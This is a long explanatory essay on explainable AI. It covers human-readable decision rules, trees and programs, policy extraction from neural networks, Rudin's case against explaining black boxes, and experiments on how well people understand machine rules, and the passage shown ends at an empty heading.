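# Can people understand the machines they work with? Human-readable algorithms, explanations and trust

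## What does it mean to understand a machine's decisions?

Explainable AI, which many researchers also call interpretable machine learning, is a field of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. People most need to understand a machine when they share a task with it. A doctor deciding which patients to admit may see a program's estimate of each patient's risk, and a player in a building game may have a computer-controlled partner that fetches materials. Both people work better if they know roughly what the machine will do next, and they need some way to tell when it is wrong.

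A machine's policy is the procedure by which it chooses an action in each situation. Some policies are short enough to write on a card. Imagine a helper that builds a house together with one person. It keeps track of the planks in a shared store and of what the person is doing, and any wood that either of them collects goes into the store as planks. Four rules make up its whole policy:

1. With fewer than 10 planks in store, if the person is collecting wood, it collects stone.
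2. With fewer than 10 planks in store, if the person is doing anything else, it collects wood.
3. With 10 planks or more, if the person is building, it crafts stairs.
4. With 10 planks or more, if the person is doing anything else, it waits.

A human-readable algorithm is a decision procedure, such as a set of rules, a small tree or a short program, that a person can follow from input to output. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) paired people with a "cobot" in the video game Minecraft whose policy consisted of small decision trees, each two questions deep with four end points. One tree inferred what the person was doing and another picked the cobot's next job. A large neural network could do the same work, but it would be a black box, because its policy would be spread over millions of numerical weights that nobody can follow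 from input to output.

*A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* (Wortman Vaughan and Wallach) describes two common ways to help people understand a machine. Designers can build a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Or they can keep a black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision, such as a list of the features that counted most towards a loan refusal. A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match how the system reached its output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a system in which one program learned to choose actions and a second learned to explain the strategy by imitating remarks from human players. The remarks could sound plausible and still misdescribe how the first program chose. The helper's four rules cannot misdescribe its choices in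 this way, because the helper chooses by following them.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

A person who works with the helper for a while forms a mental model of it, a working idea of how it behaves and where it fails. Paleja and colleagues point out that without one, the person may have to keep watching the machine to know what it is doing. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach distinguish a structural model, which is knowledge of how a system works, from a functional model, which is enough to use it. Someone who has noticed that the helper fetches materials early on and makes stairs during building has a functional model. Knowing that the helper switches at 10 planks is structural knowledge. The functional model is enough for most of an afternoon's building, but it gives no guidance when something unusual happens.

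Researchers on human-machine teams often use the related idea of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending why, and projecting what comes next. At the first level, a person sees that the helper is standing still. At the second, they understand that this is because there are enough planks and nobody is building. At the third, they can predict that it will stay still until one of those facts changes.

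Trust is harder to define. Lipton observes that if it means only confidence that a model performs well, a record of accuracy should be enough, without an explanation. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by following a machine that errs only where they would err too, but one that fails on cases they find easy needs supervision, however high its average accuracy.

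*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) proposes distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by recording what people do with the machine's advice or actions. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, notes several in which people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour. For example, a builder might rate the helper as highly trustworthy and still fetch every plank himself. For the quality of the work, the goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers have devised several measures of this. Following the machine when it is wrong is overreliance. An explanation that only makes people trust a machine more could lead to either appropriate reliance or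 overreliance.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton calls a model transparent when people have some understanding of how it works, and he distinguishes three senses of the word.

The strictest standard is simulatability, which requires that a person can contemplate the whole model at once and step through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. The helper meets it easily. Large models can fail it whether they use rules or networks, and Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree can also grow much faster than any path through it. A tree twelve yes-or-no questions deep can have 4,096 end points, yet each decision takes only twelve steps, so a person could trace any single decision without ever being able to survey the whole tree.

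Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself, as the input "planks in store" does. Lipton warns against accepting this notion too readily. He gives the example of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so it is a mistake to read the weight as a fact about vaccines.

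Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Lipton noted in 2016 that modern deep learning had no such guarantee. This does not apply to the helper, since nobody trained it. But if a learning program had produced the same four rules, people could read them and still not know what rules retraining on next month's data would produce.

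Some later writers treat the senses as nested. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, holds that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If "planks in store" were replaced with "variable 7" in the four rules, a person could still compute every output without knowing what the machine is responding to. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by the same three senses, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

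### Three levels of evaluation

These senses describe models, not whether a particular person understands one. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged such understanding by some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

- **Application-grounded:** real people do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the system, for instance, and the researcher checks whether the explanations help them catch more errors. Explanations that humans have written serve as the baseline.
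- **Human-grounded:** real people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, so the experiment is cheaper and the pool of participants larger.
- **Functionally-grounded:** nobody takes part. The researcher scores the model on a formal stand-in for understandability, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question.

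In an application-grounded study of the helper, researchers would time people building houses with it. In a human-grounded study, they would show people the rules and ask them questions. In a functionally-grounded study, they could count the four rules and judge that number small, without testing anyone.

Few papers on explainable AI test their claims on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers in the field and found that only 128, or 0.7%, did so. The true share is probably higher, because they identified human studies by searching titles and abstracts for particular phrases. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found that one in five included an evaluation with users.

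### Three tests on the four-rule helper

Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of human-grounded experiments include two tests that have right and wrong answers. Both are easy to run on the helper. If the person can be collecting wood, collecting stone, building or waiting, its policy covers eight situations:

| The person is | Fewer than 10 planks | 10 planks or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| collecting wood | collects stone | waits |
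| collecting stone | collects wood | waits |
| building | collects wood | crafts stairs |
| waiting | collects wood | waits |

**Predicting the next action.** In a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person is given an explanation and an input and must predict the machine's output. For example, if the store holds 6 planks and the person is collecting wood, the correct prediction is that the helper collects stone. If the store holds 14 planks and the person is collecting stone, the correct prediction is that the helper waits. The prediction has to match the machine's output even when that output is a mistake. In the second case, an experienced builder may answer that the helper makes stairs, because a good partner would. That answer is reasonable given the job, but it is wrong because the helper waits.

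*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned Lipton's senses into questions of this type. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what a mathematical formula would output, which measured simulatability, and questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval, which measured decomposability. Donald Michie's criteria for machine learning and a later formula for comprehensibility are also based on what people can do with what a machine has learned.

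**Saying what would have to change.** In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the input and the output and must say what would produce a different output. Suppose the store holds 12 planks, the person is collecting wood, and the helper waits. To get stairs, the person has to start building. To get stone, three planks have to leave the store. To get more wood, two things have to change: the store has to drop below 10 planks, and the person has to stop collecting wood. Paleja and colleagues asked people watching their cobot at work what it would do next, what would have to hold for it to mine cobblestone, and what the person could do to make it chop wood. Knowing what would change the machine's action is directly useful to a teammate, who can use it to steer the machine.

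Understanding a machine's decisions can mean judging whether its rules guarantee acceptable behaviour in every situation they allow, which is called validation. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how things unfold over time, and asked whether following them would always lead the blue team to win a game of capture the flag. A set of rules counted as valid only if every plan that obeyed it ended in a blue win. Blue players had to keep away from red players, which is a safety requirement (nothing bad happens), and to reach the flag and bring it home, which is a liveness requirement (something good eventually happens). Earlier studies had asked the much narrower question of whether one given course of events satisfied a formula. Designers of risky systems care about the broader question. Doshi-Velez and Kim note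 that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail, so people hope to check its reasoning instead.

The helper fails validation. Suppose the walls are up, 10 planks are in store, and the person is waiting for the helper to make the stairs they need to go on. The helper crafts stairs only while the person is building, so it waits too. Waiting changes neither the number of planks nor what the person is doing, so both wait forever. Nothing unsafe happens, but the house is never finished.

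No single cell of the table looks alarming, so someone could fill in all eight correctly, answer every question about what would have to change, and still miss the deadlock. It appears only when one traces how the rules interact with the person's habits over time. The deadlock is also easy to fix badly. If the helper crafts stairs when the person is building *or waiting*, this deadlock goes away, but a person who collects stone until the stairs turn up will still find the helper waiting. Crafting stairs whenever there are 10 planks would fix both cases but might use up wood that the person wanted for the walls.

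### Why feeling sure is not a test

Most people who read the four rules would say they understood them, even though the rules contain a deadlock. Many of the human evaluations that Suh and colleagues reviewed did little more than record that kind of impression. Some amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which has no wrong answer and so doesn't test understanding.

People's impression that they understand a system would still be useful if it rose and fell with their actual understanding. In the study by Siu and colleagues, 62 participants rated their confidence in each answer. They were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to help anyone decide whose judgement to accept. The 13 participants who already knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying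 and checking systems, were highly confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though 13 people are too few to rule out a small difference. Machine learning professionals seem to have the same problem. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach report a study of data scientists who were enthusiastic about two popular explanation tools and often over-trusted them, though few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

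### Knowing the task and knowing the machine

Studies in this area use the word "expert" differently. In the capture-the-flag study, the experts were people familiar with formal methods. Paleja and colleagues called fast Minecraft builders "experts" and slower ones "novices", although everyone had played for at least 20 hours, and the labels had nothing to do with knowledge of AI. So "non-expert" can mean a person who does not know the task or a person who does not know how the machine works. An experienced nurse, for example, may never have seen a decision tree. For the question of whether people can understand the machines they work with, the most important non-experts are people without training in machine learning or formal logic, however good they are at their jobs.

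Sometimes a reader needs both kinds of knowledge. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model consisted of readable rules, including one by which asthma lowered a patient's risk. Reading that rule took no special skill, but seeing that it was odd required knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers were puzzled at first, but eventually worked out that hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received excellent treatment and tended to do well. The model had learned its rule from the records of those outcomes.

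## How are human-readable algorithms made, and do they perform worse?

A learning program produced the pneumonia rules, and researchers have since developed other ways to make algorithms that a person can read. They can search for the best short list of rules, copy a neural network into a decision tree, train a tree from scratch, or have a language model write a program. For predictions from tables of data, such as credit records, readable algorithms often perform as well as black boxes, despite the common worry that they must perform worse. That worry is better justified for images, language and complicated control tasks.

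### A rule list, a tree and a program

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a list of three rules, plus a default, for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
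3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. The list predicts an arrest for a 23-year-old with three prior offences, but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. Anyone can work that out from the list, and can object to its first rule, which predicts an arrest even for a young man with no record.

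Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors and informs bail and parole decisions in American courts. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it, so this comparison doesn't show that a short list can match a neural network. Better evidence comes from other studies she cites, in which readable models and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. The short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

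The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

fraction of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Older methods add one condition at a time and later trim the ones that don't help, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS proves that its list is the best possible for the chosen λ. It took less than a minute on the Florida data, though problems of this type are hard in general and can become impractical to solve as they grow.

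In a decision tree, the result of each test determines which test comes next. The building helper's four rules fit into a small tree that first checks the number of planks and then what the person is doing. The four end points, called leaves, hold the actions. Unlike the arrest list, which makes one prediction per person, the helper acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. This makes a good policy harder to learn than a good prediction.

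Programs can also serve as policies. In the game Lunar Lander, a policy receives the position, speed and tilt of a spacecraft and decides at each moment whether to fire one of three engines. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a 59-line program that divides the descent into three phases. High up, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 in the game's units, and otherwise corrects any tilt. Lower down, the speed limit drops to 0.5 and the program also corrects sideways drift. Near the ground, the limit is 0.2. An engineer who thinks the craft lands too hard can change that last number and run the program again.

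### Copying a neural network into a tree

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns a policy by trial and error, guided by rewards. This works well for neural networks but usually not for decision trees. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore introduced VIPER, a method that trains a network first and then uses it to teach a tree.

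The obvious approach would be to record what the network does and fit a tree to the records. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never got into, for which the records hold no examples. VIPER gets around this by having the tree play too:

1. Run the network and record each situation along with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
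3. Run the tree, and for every situation that comes up, record what the network would have done.
4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree, and go back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would lose more reward. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. A wrong push does little harm when the pole is upright, but loses all the reward still to come when the pole is about to fall. VIPER weights each situation by the network's estimate of total future reward, minus its estimate if the worst available action is taken first. Estimates of 200 and 195 give a weight of 5, while estimates of 200 and 20 give a weight of 180, so the second situation is 36 times as likely to enter the sample from which VIPER fits the next tree. A small tree can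 then use its few tests for the situations where the choice of action matters most.

The saving in size was large. In the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree needed 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, and copying without the weights took 7,967. How small a tree could be depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
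| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 (perfect) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (perfect) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (perfect) | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The cart-pole tree is a single test that decides which way to push, which anyone could memorise, whereas the Atari tree contains 384 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not interpretable in Lipton's sense of simulatability, because people cannot carry out the computations themselves. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

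Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that software could check, and their simplified Pong shows why. The 31-node tree had played perfectly in ordinary games, but a program that either proves a claim about a policy or finds a case that breaks it found a failure within seconds. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The researchers traced the failure to part of the tree and added one test at the top that chose a safer action. A second check proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, so the copying had introduced it, but the researchers could not tell whether the network had flaws of its own.

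### Training a tree directly

Copying requires a good network. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained trees by reinforcement learning, without a network to copy. They used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible.

The difficulty is that reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by making tiny changes to its numbers in whichever direction increases the reward. A yes-or-no test gives it no direction to follow, because a tiny change to the threshold nearly always leaves the answer the same. Paleja and colleagues therefore started with soft tests, whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1:

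y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of features describing the situation, w gives each feature a weight, b is a threshold, and α controls how sharply the output rises around the threshold. An output of 0.7 favours one branch over the other. Such a tree is hard to read because every test mixes all the features and none gives a definite answer.

The tests become readable when each one uses a single feature and gives a plain yes or no. During training, the tree uses these hard tests to choose actions, but the learning program calculates its adjustments as if the tests were still soft. This lets the tree's numbers improve even though the finished tree contains only ordinary tests, and anyone can trace a decision down a single branch.

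The leaves are less definite because each holds probabilities for different actions, though the training penalises leaves that spread their probability widely. Trees with one fixed action per leaf would have been easier to understand, but they did not learn as well. Someone who reads the finished tree may therefore know only that the machine will probably take a certain action, such as fetching an onion.

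Small trees also trained badly, so Paleja and colleagues started with 256 leaves and pruned afterwards. Their pruning program works down from the top and tracks which values each feature can still take. If one test shows that a pot is full, a second test of the same fact further down can have only one result, so the program removes that test and the branch that can never be reached. It also removes tests whose threshold lies outside the feature's range. This pruning doesn't change what the tree does, and it reduced the 256 leaves to two in one kitchen and three in the other.

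That is a large reduction, but it also means that the big trees had been choosing between only two or three options. Training had used very little of the available size, which suggests that the learning method limited these trees more than any size cap did.

### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, several teams have had language models write policies as code. Guo and colleagues started with ten programs written by GPT-4o, ran each through ten landings, kept the better ones and asked the model to write new versions of them. The process worked best when the prompts included statistics on the landings and descriptions of what went wrong. With about 45 requests to the model, programs made this way landed successfully 40% of the time, compared with 22% and 16% for two methods that gave the model less information.

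With 200 requests, the best program landed successfully 70% of the time. A neural network trained on a similar amount of play succeeded 60% of the time but had a higher average reward, 214 against 144. The program tended either to land well or to fail completely. Its lead in successful landings may be luck, because Guo and colleagues give no margin of error for the 70%, and a score based on ten landings can easily move by ten points. They measured readability by counting lines of code and branches, and did not ask anyone to read the program.

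Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, gave the language model images of each program's behaviour, so that it had evidence of how a program failed as well as its score. They report results comparable to a neural network's in Lunar Lander and in Car Racing, where the policy has to steer using images of the track. Each program came with a short English summary of its strategy. The code determines what the machine does, and the summary could misdescribe it, as any explanation could. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) also uses a language model to improve programs, but for games with several players. The model keeps revising a program until it wins more than 60% of its games against earlier programs.

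These experiments cover a few simple games, and language models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. But a program can include calculations that a tree would need hundreds of tests for, so it may stay short on tasks where a tree becomes huge.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, a black box with an added explanation is not a good enough substitute for a human-readable algorithm. An explanation that matched the black box in every respect could replace it, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong. If an explanation agrees with its black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, or 100 of every 1,000 people.

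Someone who runs both models can find those 100 people by comparing outputs. Cases where the outputs agree for different reasons are harder to notice. Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never used race. Rudin says journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS. They fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race, which did not follow.

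The objection also applies to trees if they only explain another policy's actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) copy a policy into a tree, much as VIPER does, and have a language model put the relevant branch into words. The original policy still chooses the actions, so the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be unfaithful. If the tree chose the actions instead, the branch would be the real reason for each one.

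Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, which had run a competition for researchers to build black boxes that predict loan defaults and then explain how those models work. Seven types of model, including an eight-layer neural network, scored between 70% and 74% on new cases, and a readable model scored highest. A decision tree with seven leaves scored about 72% and took a computer 8.1 seconds to find.

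### Why many good models should include a readable one

The FICO result fits a pattern that the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. For many datasets, a large number of quite different models are almost equally accurate. On the FICO data, scrambling one feature, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, raised one good model's error measure by 18% and another's by only 2%.

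Rudin and colleagues argue that a large collection of good models will probably include simple ones. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model within some distance δ that makes nearly the same predictions. If the collection of good models is big enough to hold four separate balls of radius δ, each ball must contain a simple model, so at least four simple models are also good. A bigger collection can hold more balls, and therefore more simple models.

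Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that a large collection of about equally good models tends to occur when outcomes are noisy, as when two borrowers have identical records but only one repays. A complicated model can fit this noise in old data, but doing so does not improve its predictions for new cases and often makes them worse. Analysts then have to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Rudin found this when she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York. Complicated methods did no better than a simple one, and the simple one let power engineers understand what it was doing and point out problems in the data.

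This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The argument holds only if every complicated model has a simple model close to it, which may not be true. Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computation and people who know the subject well, and Rudin acknowledges that many organisations lack such people.

### Images, language and control

Rudin accepts that the argument has limits and that very complex neural networks dominate both vision and language. Image recognition has little of the noise that produces many equally good models, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Short rules don't help with images either, since a rule about three pixels would mean nothing to anyone.

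Her 2018 paper describes a partial answer for images. A network can learn to compare parts of a new picture with parts of examples, and classify a bird by how closely its head and throat resemble those of a known sparrow. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The comparison determines the classification, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. But ordinary neural network layers still calculate the resemblance, so a person can see which throat the network matched but can't follow why it rated the two as similar.

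In control tasks, noise is often not the main difficulty, so the Rashomon argument gives less reason for optimism. Cart-pole still has a one-test solution. The half-cheetah tree reached 96% of its network's score, so a tree can handle complicated movement, but it needed thousands of tests. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied networks into several kinds of small program and found that no single kind offered the best balance of readability and performance across tasks.

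A readable policy also needs features and actions that people have words for. VIPER's Atari tree used the position and speed of the ball and paddle, whereas its teacher worked from raw images, so someone first had to extract those quantities from the images. In the kitchen game, Paleja and colleagues described each situation with 13 yes-or-no features, such as what each player was holding and whether a pot was ready. The actions were whole jobs such as "get an onion", and a separate program worked out the steps across the floor. With single steps as actions and pixels as features, the same behaviour would have needed a far larger tree. But a tree cannot respond to anything its features leave out, even if it is obvious to the person playing.

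Even with this help, the trees did worse than the networks in training. In the first kitchen, a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass items across it. In the second, they could work alone, but soups that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more and were easier to make if the players shared ingredients.

| Policy | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained tree | 315 | 171 |
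| Trained neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written rule, each player working alone | not reported | 306 |
| Hand-written rule, players cooperating | not reported | 408 |

The tree scored 22% less than the network in the first kitchen and 42% less in the second. Some of this gap may be due to training rather than readability, because Paleja and colleagues trained each tree alongside one partner that was learning at the same time, but trained each network with 96 partners of varying skill. The scores come from games with simulated partners, before any of the study's participants had played.

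The hand-written rules' scores weaken the case that readability lowers performance. In the second kitchen, a simple cooperative rule beat the network by 113 points, and even the rule for working alone did slightly better than the network. The cooperative rule had an advantage because both players followed it, which a human partner might not do. Still, a simple strategy worth 408 points existed in that kitchen, and neither training method found it.

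## How complex can a rule be before people cannot use it?

Designers usually judge how readable an algorithm is by its size, such as the number of tests in a tree or lines in a program. Experiments have not found a single size at which rules become unusable. New concepts seem to slow people down more than extra lines do, and people find it harder to say whether a change would alter an answer than to predict the answer. The limit can be low. In one trial, people who studied a correct strategy for a simple game, seven rules long when written out in full, chose worse moves than people who had only practised on examples.

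### Tables, trees, text and programs

Designers can write the same policy in several forms. The building helper's four rules, for instance, contain the same information as the table of its behaviour in eight situations. A decision table like that one lists every combination of conditions, so the reader only has to find the right cell. Huysmans and colleagues compared tables with trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). People preferred the tables and were more accurate with them on a credit-scoring task, as Lage, Chen and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

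Tables grow quickly, though. If the helper also had to check whether the walls were up, the table would grow from eight cells to sixteen, while the list of rules might need only one more line. Lage and colleagues also mention a study of games in which people preferred trees to tables, so the best form probably depends on the task.

Rules can also be harder to use when their order matters. In an ordered list, such as Rudin's list for predicting arrests, a reader has to rule out the earlier rules before using a later one. A decision set has no order, so the reader only has to find a rule that fits. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from ordered lists.

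Silva and colleagues ran a small test of policies in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They gave 15 people a tree, a rule list and a small neural network for the cart-pole task, and asked them to work out what each would do in given situations. The network had no activation functions, the steps that let a network do more than multiply and add, so it was about as easy to follow as a network can be. The sample was large enough to try out the test but too small to settle which form works best.

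*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a larger experiment, with 231 people recruited online. They predicted an agent's decisions better from a decision tree or a program than from a modified text description, and the tree helped more. But they rated the modified text as more useful than either, and the program as the hardest to use. People with more computer science experience viewed trees and programs more favourably. A designer who asked non-experts which form they liked could therefore have chosen one that made the agent harder to predict.

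### New concepts take longer than extra lines

Lage and colleagues studied what makes one set of rules harder to use than another of the same kind. They wrote decision sets about the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge. According to one rule, an alien that was calm, or that was nodding in sunny weather, would accept either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains.

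Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed data from the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and did not take a long break partway through. Participants had the rules in front of them and answered three types of question. In simulation questions, they chose a food or medicine that would satisfy the alien. In verification questions, they said whether a given recommendation would satisfy it. In counterfactual questions, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change their verdict on a recommendation.

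They varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition came up. The table gives the average extra time for a correct answer. Where it gives a range, one figure comes from the food version and the other from the medicine version.

| What increased | Extra time per step | Extra time over the whole range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New concepts, from 1 to 5 | about 6 seconds | about 24 seconds |
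| Lines, from 2 to 10 | about 1 second | 8 to 9 seconds |
| Terms in each rule's output, from 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds | 5 to 7 seconds |
| Appearances of each condition, from 2 to 5 | 1 to 2 seconds, possibly none | 3 to 6 seconds, possibly none |

New concepts added the most time, and repetition added so little that the effect may be due to chance. The effect of length is less certain than it looks in the table, because it was statistically clear in only one of the two versions. In an earlier round of these experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an extra line added about three times as much time as in the table, though still less than a new concept did.

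The comparison was also somewhat biased against concepts, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skim past most of the extra lines. So the results don't show that a concept is harder than a line people have to read and use. They do suggest that a designer can add rules for separate situations without making the task much harder, as long as readers can see at a glance which rule applies.

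Contrary to their expectations, Lage and colleagues found that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when rules spelled out their conditions each time than when they used a separately defined term. For example, the helper's designer might define a site as "stocked" when the walls are up and the store holds at least 10 planks, so that later rules can say "stocked" instead of repeating both conditions. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make rules harder to scan, since the reader has to find the definition and come back.

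More complexity did not clearly make participants less accurate. Lage and colleagues had told them to put accuracy before speed, so they probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. Unlike many of the people recruited, these participants had also shown during practice that they could do the task. Someone playing Minecraft with a cobot may not have another 20 seconds to think, so they might make mistakes that these participants avoided. Lage and colleagues cite a study of house-price models in which people simulated longer models less accurately.

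People got counterfactual questions wrong more often than simulation questions, and in most of the experiments they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. This is a problem for people who want to steer a machine teammate.

### Names that readers already know

A definition may be more helpful if it names something familiar. Some learning programs invent intermediate concepts to use in their rules. A program learning about families might combine "mother" and "father" into a new concept, then define a grandparent as the parent of a parent. If it labels the new concept "p1", readers have to work out that it means "parent" before they can use the rule.

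In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found that both unnamed concepts of this type and a program's complexity affected how well people understood it. Lage and colleagues cite another study in which familiar intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. The aliens' concepts were new to everyone, which may be why naming them did not help.

Familiar words can also shorten a long rule. In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) consider a decision-tree branch with 50 numerical conditions, which hardly anyone could analyse as a whole. They suggest replacing groups of conditions with ordinary descriptions, such as "a large, light object", or with a typical example, such as a bucket. But "large" does not specify a boundary, so a reader who can apply the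 description to a bucket or a matchbox may not be able to predict what the machine will do with an object between the two in size.

### Machines that teach

Lage and colleagues left the rules on the screen. A person who works beside a machine usually has to remember them, and may hope to learn something about the job from them as well. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, made this kind of teaching part of his criteria for the field in 1988. As Kovalerchuk and colleagues summarise them, there are three levels:

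- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than people who studied the data alone.

A program that learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) meets the weak criterion if it plays better after more games. It meets the strong criterion if it also prints its strategy as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if people who study those rules play better than people who study only the games. The rule lists, trees and programs in the previous section meet the strong criterion, but a designer can't tell by reading them or counting their lines whether they meet the ultra-strong one.

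Muggleton and colleagues made the idea measurable by defining a program's comprehensibility as the mean accuracy with which people apply it to new cases after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. Suppose three people read the helper's four rules, hand back the card, and predict its action in all eight situations. If they get eight, six and four right, that is 18 out of 24, so the rules' comprehensibility for these people is 75%. A group of programmers might score higher on the same rules. Muggleton and colleagues measure study time separately, because 75% after two minutes of study is a better result than 75% after twenty.

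They also report an experiment on a relational concept, which depends on how things are connected rather than on what each is like by itself. "Grandparent" is relational because you can't tell whether someone is a grandparent by looking at them alone. A program called Metagol learned the experiment's concept from examples and wrote a definition. Participants could not learn the concept from the examples alone, but people could apply the program's definition correctly. Some rules are therefore hard to discover but easy to use, and reading such a rule may be enough even if watching the machine at work may teach a person very little.

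### The explanatory effect

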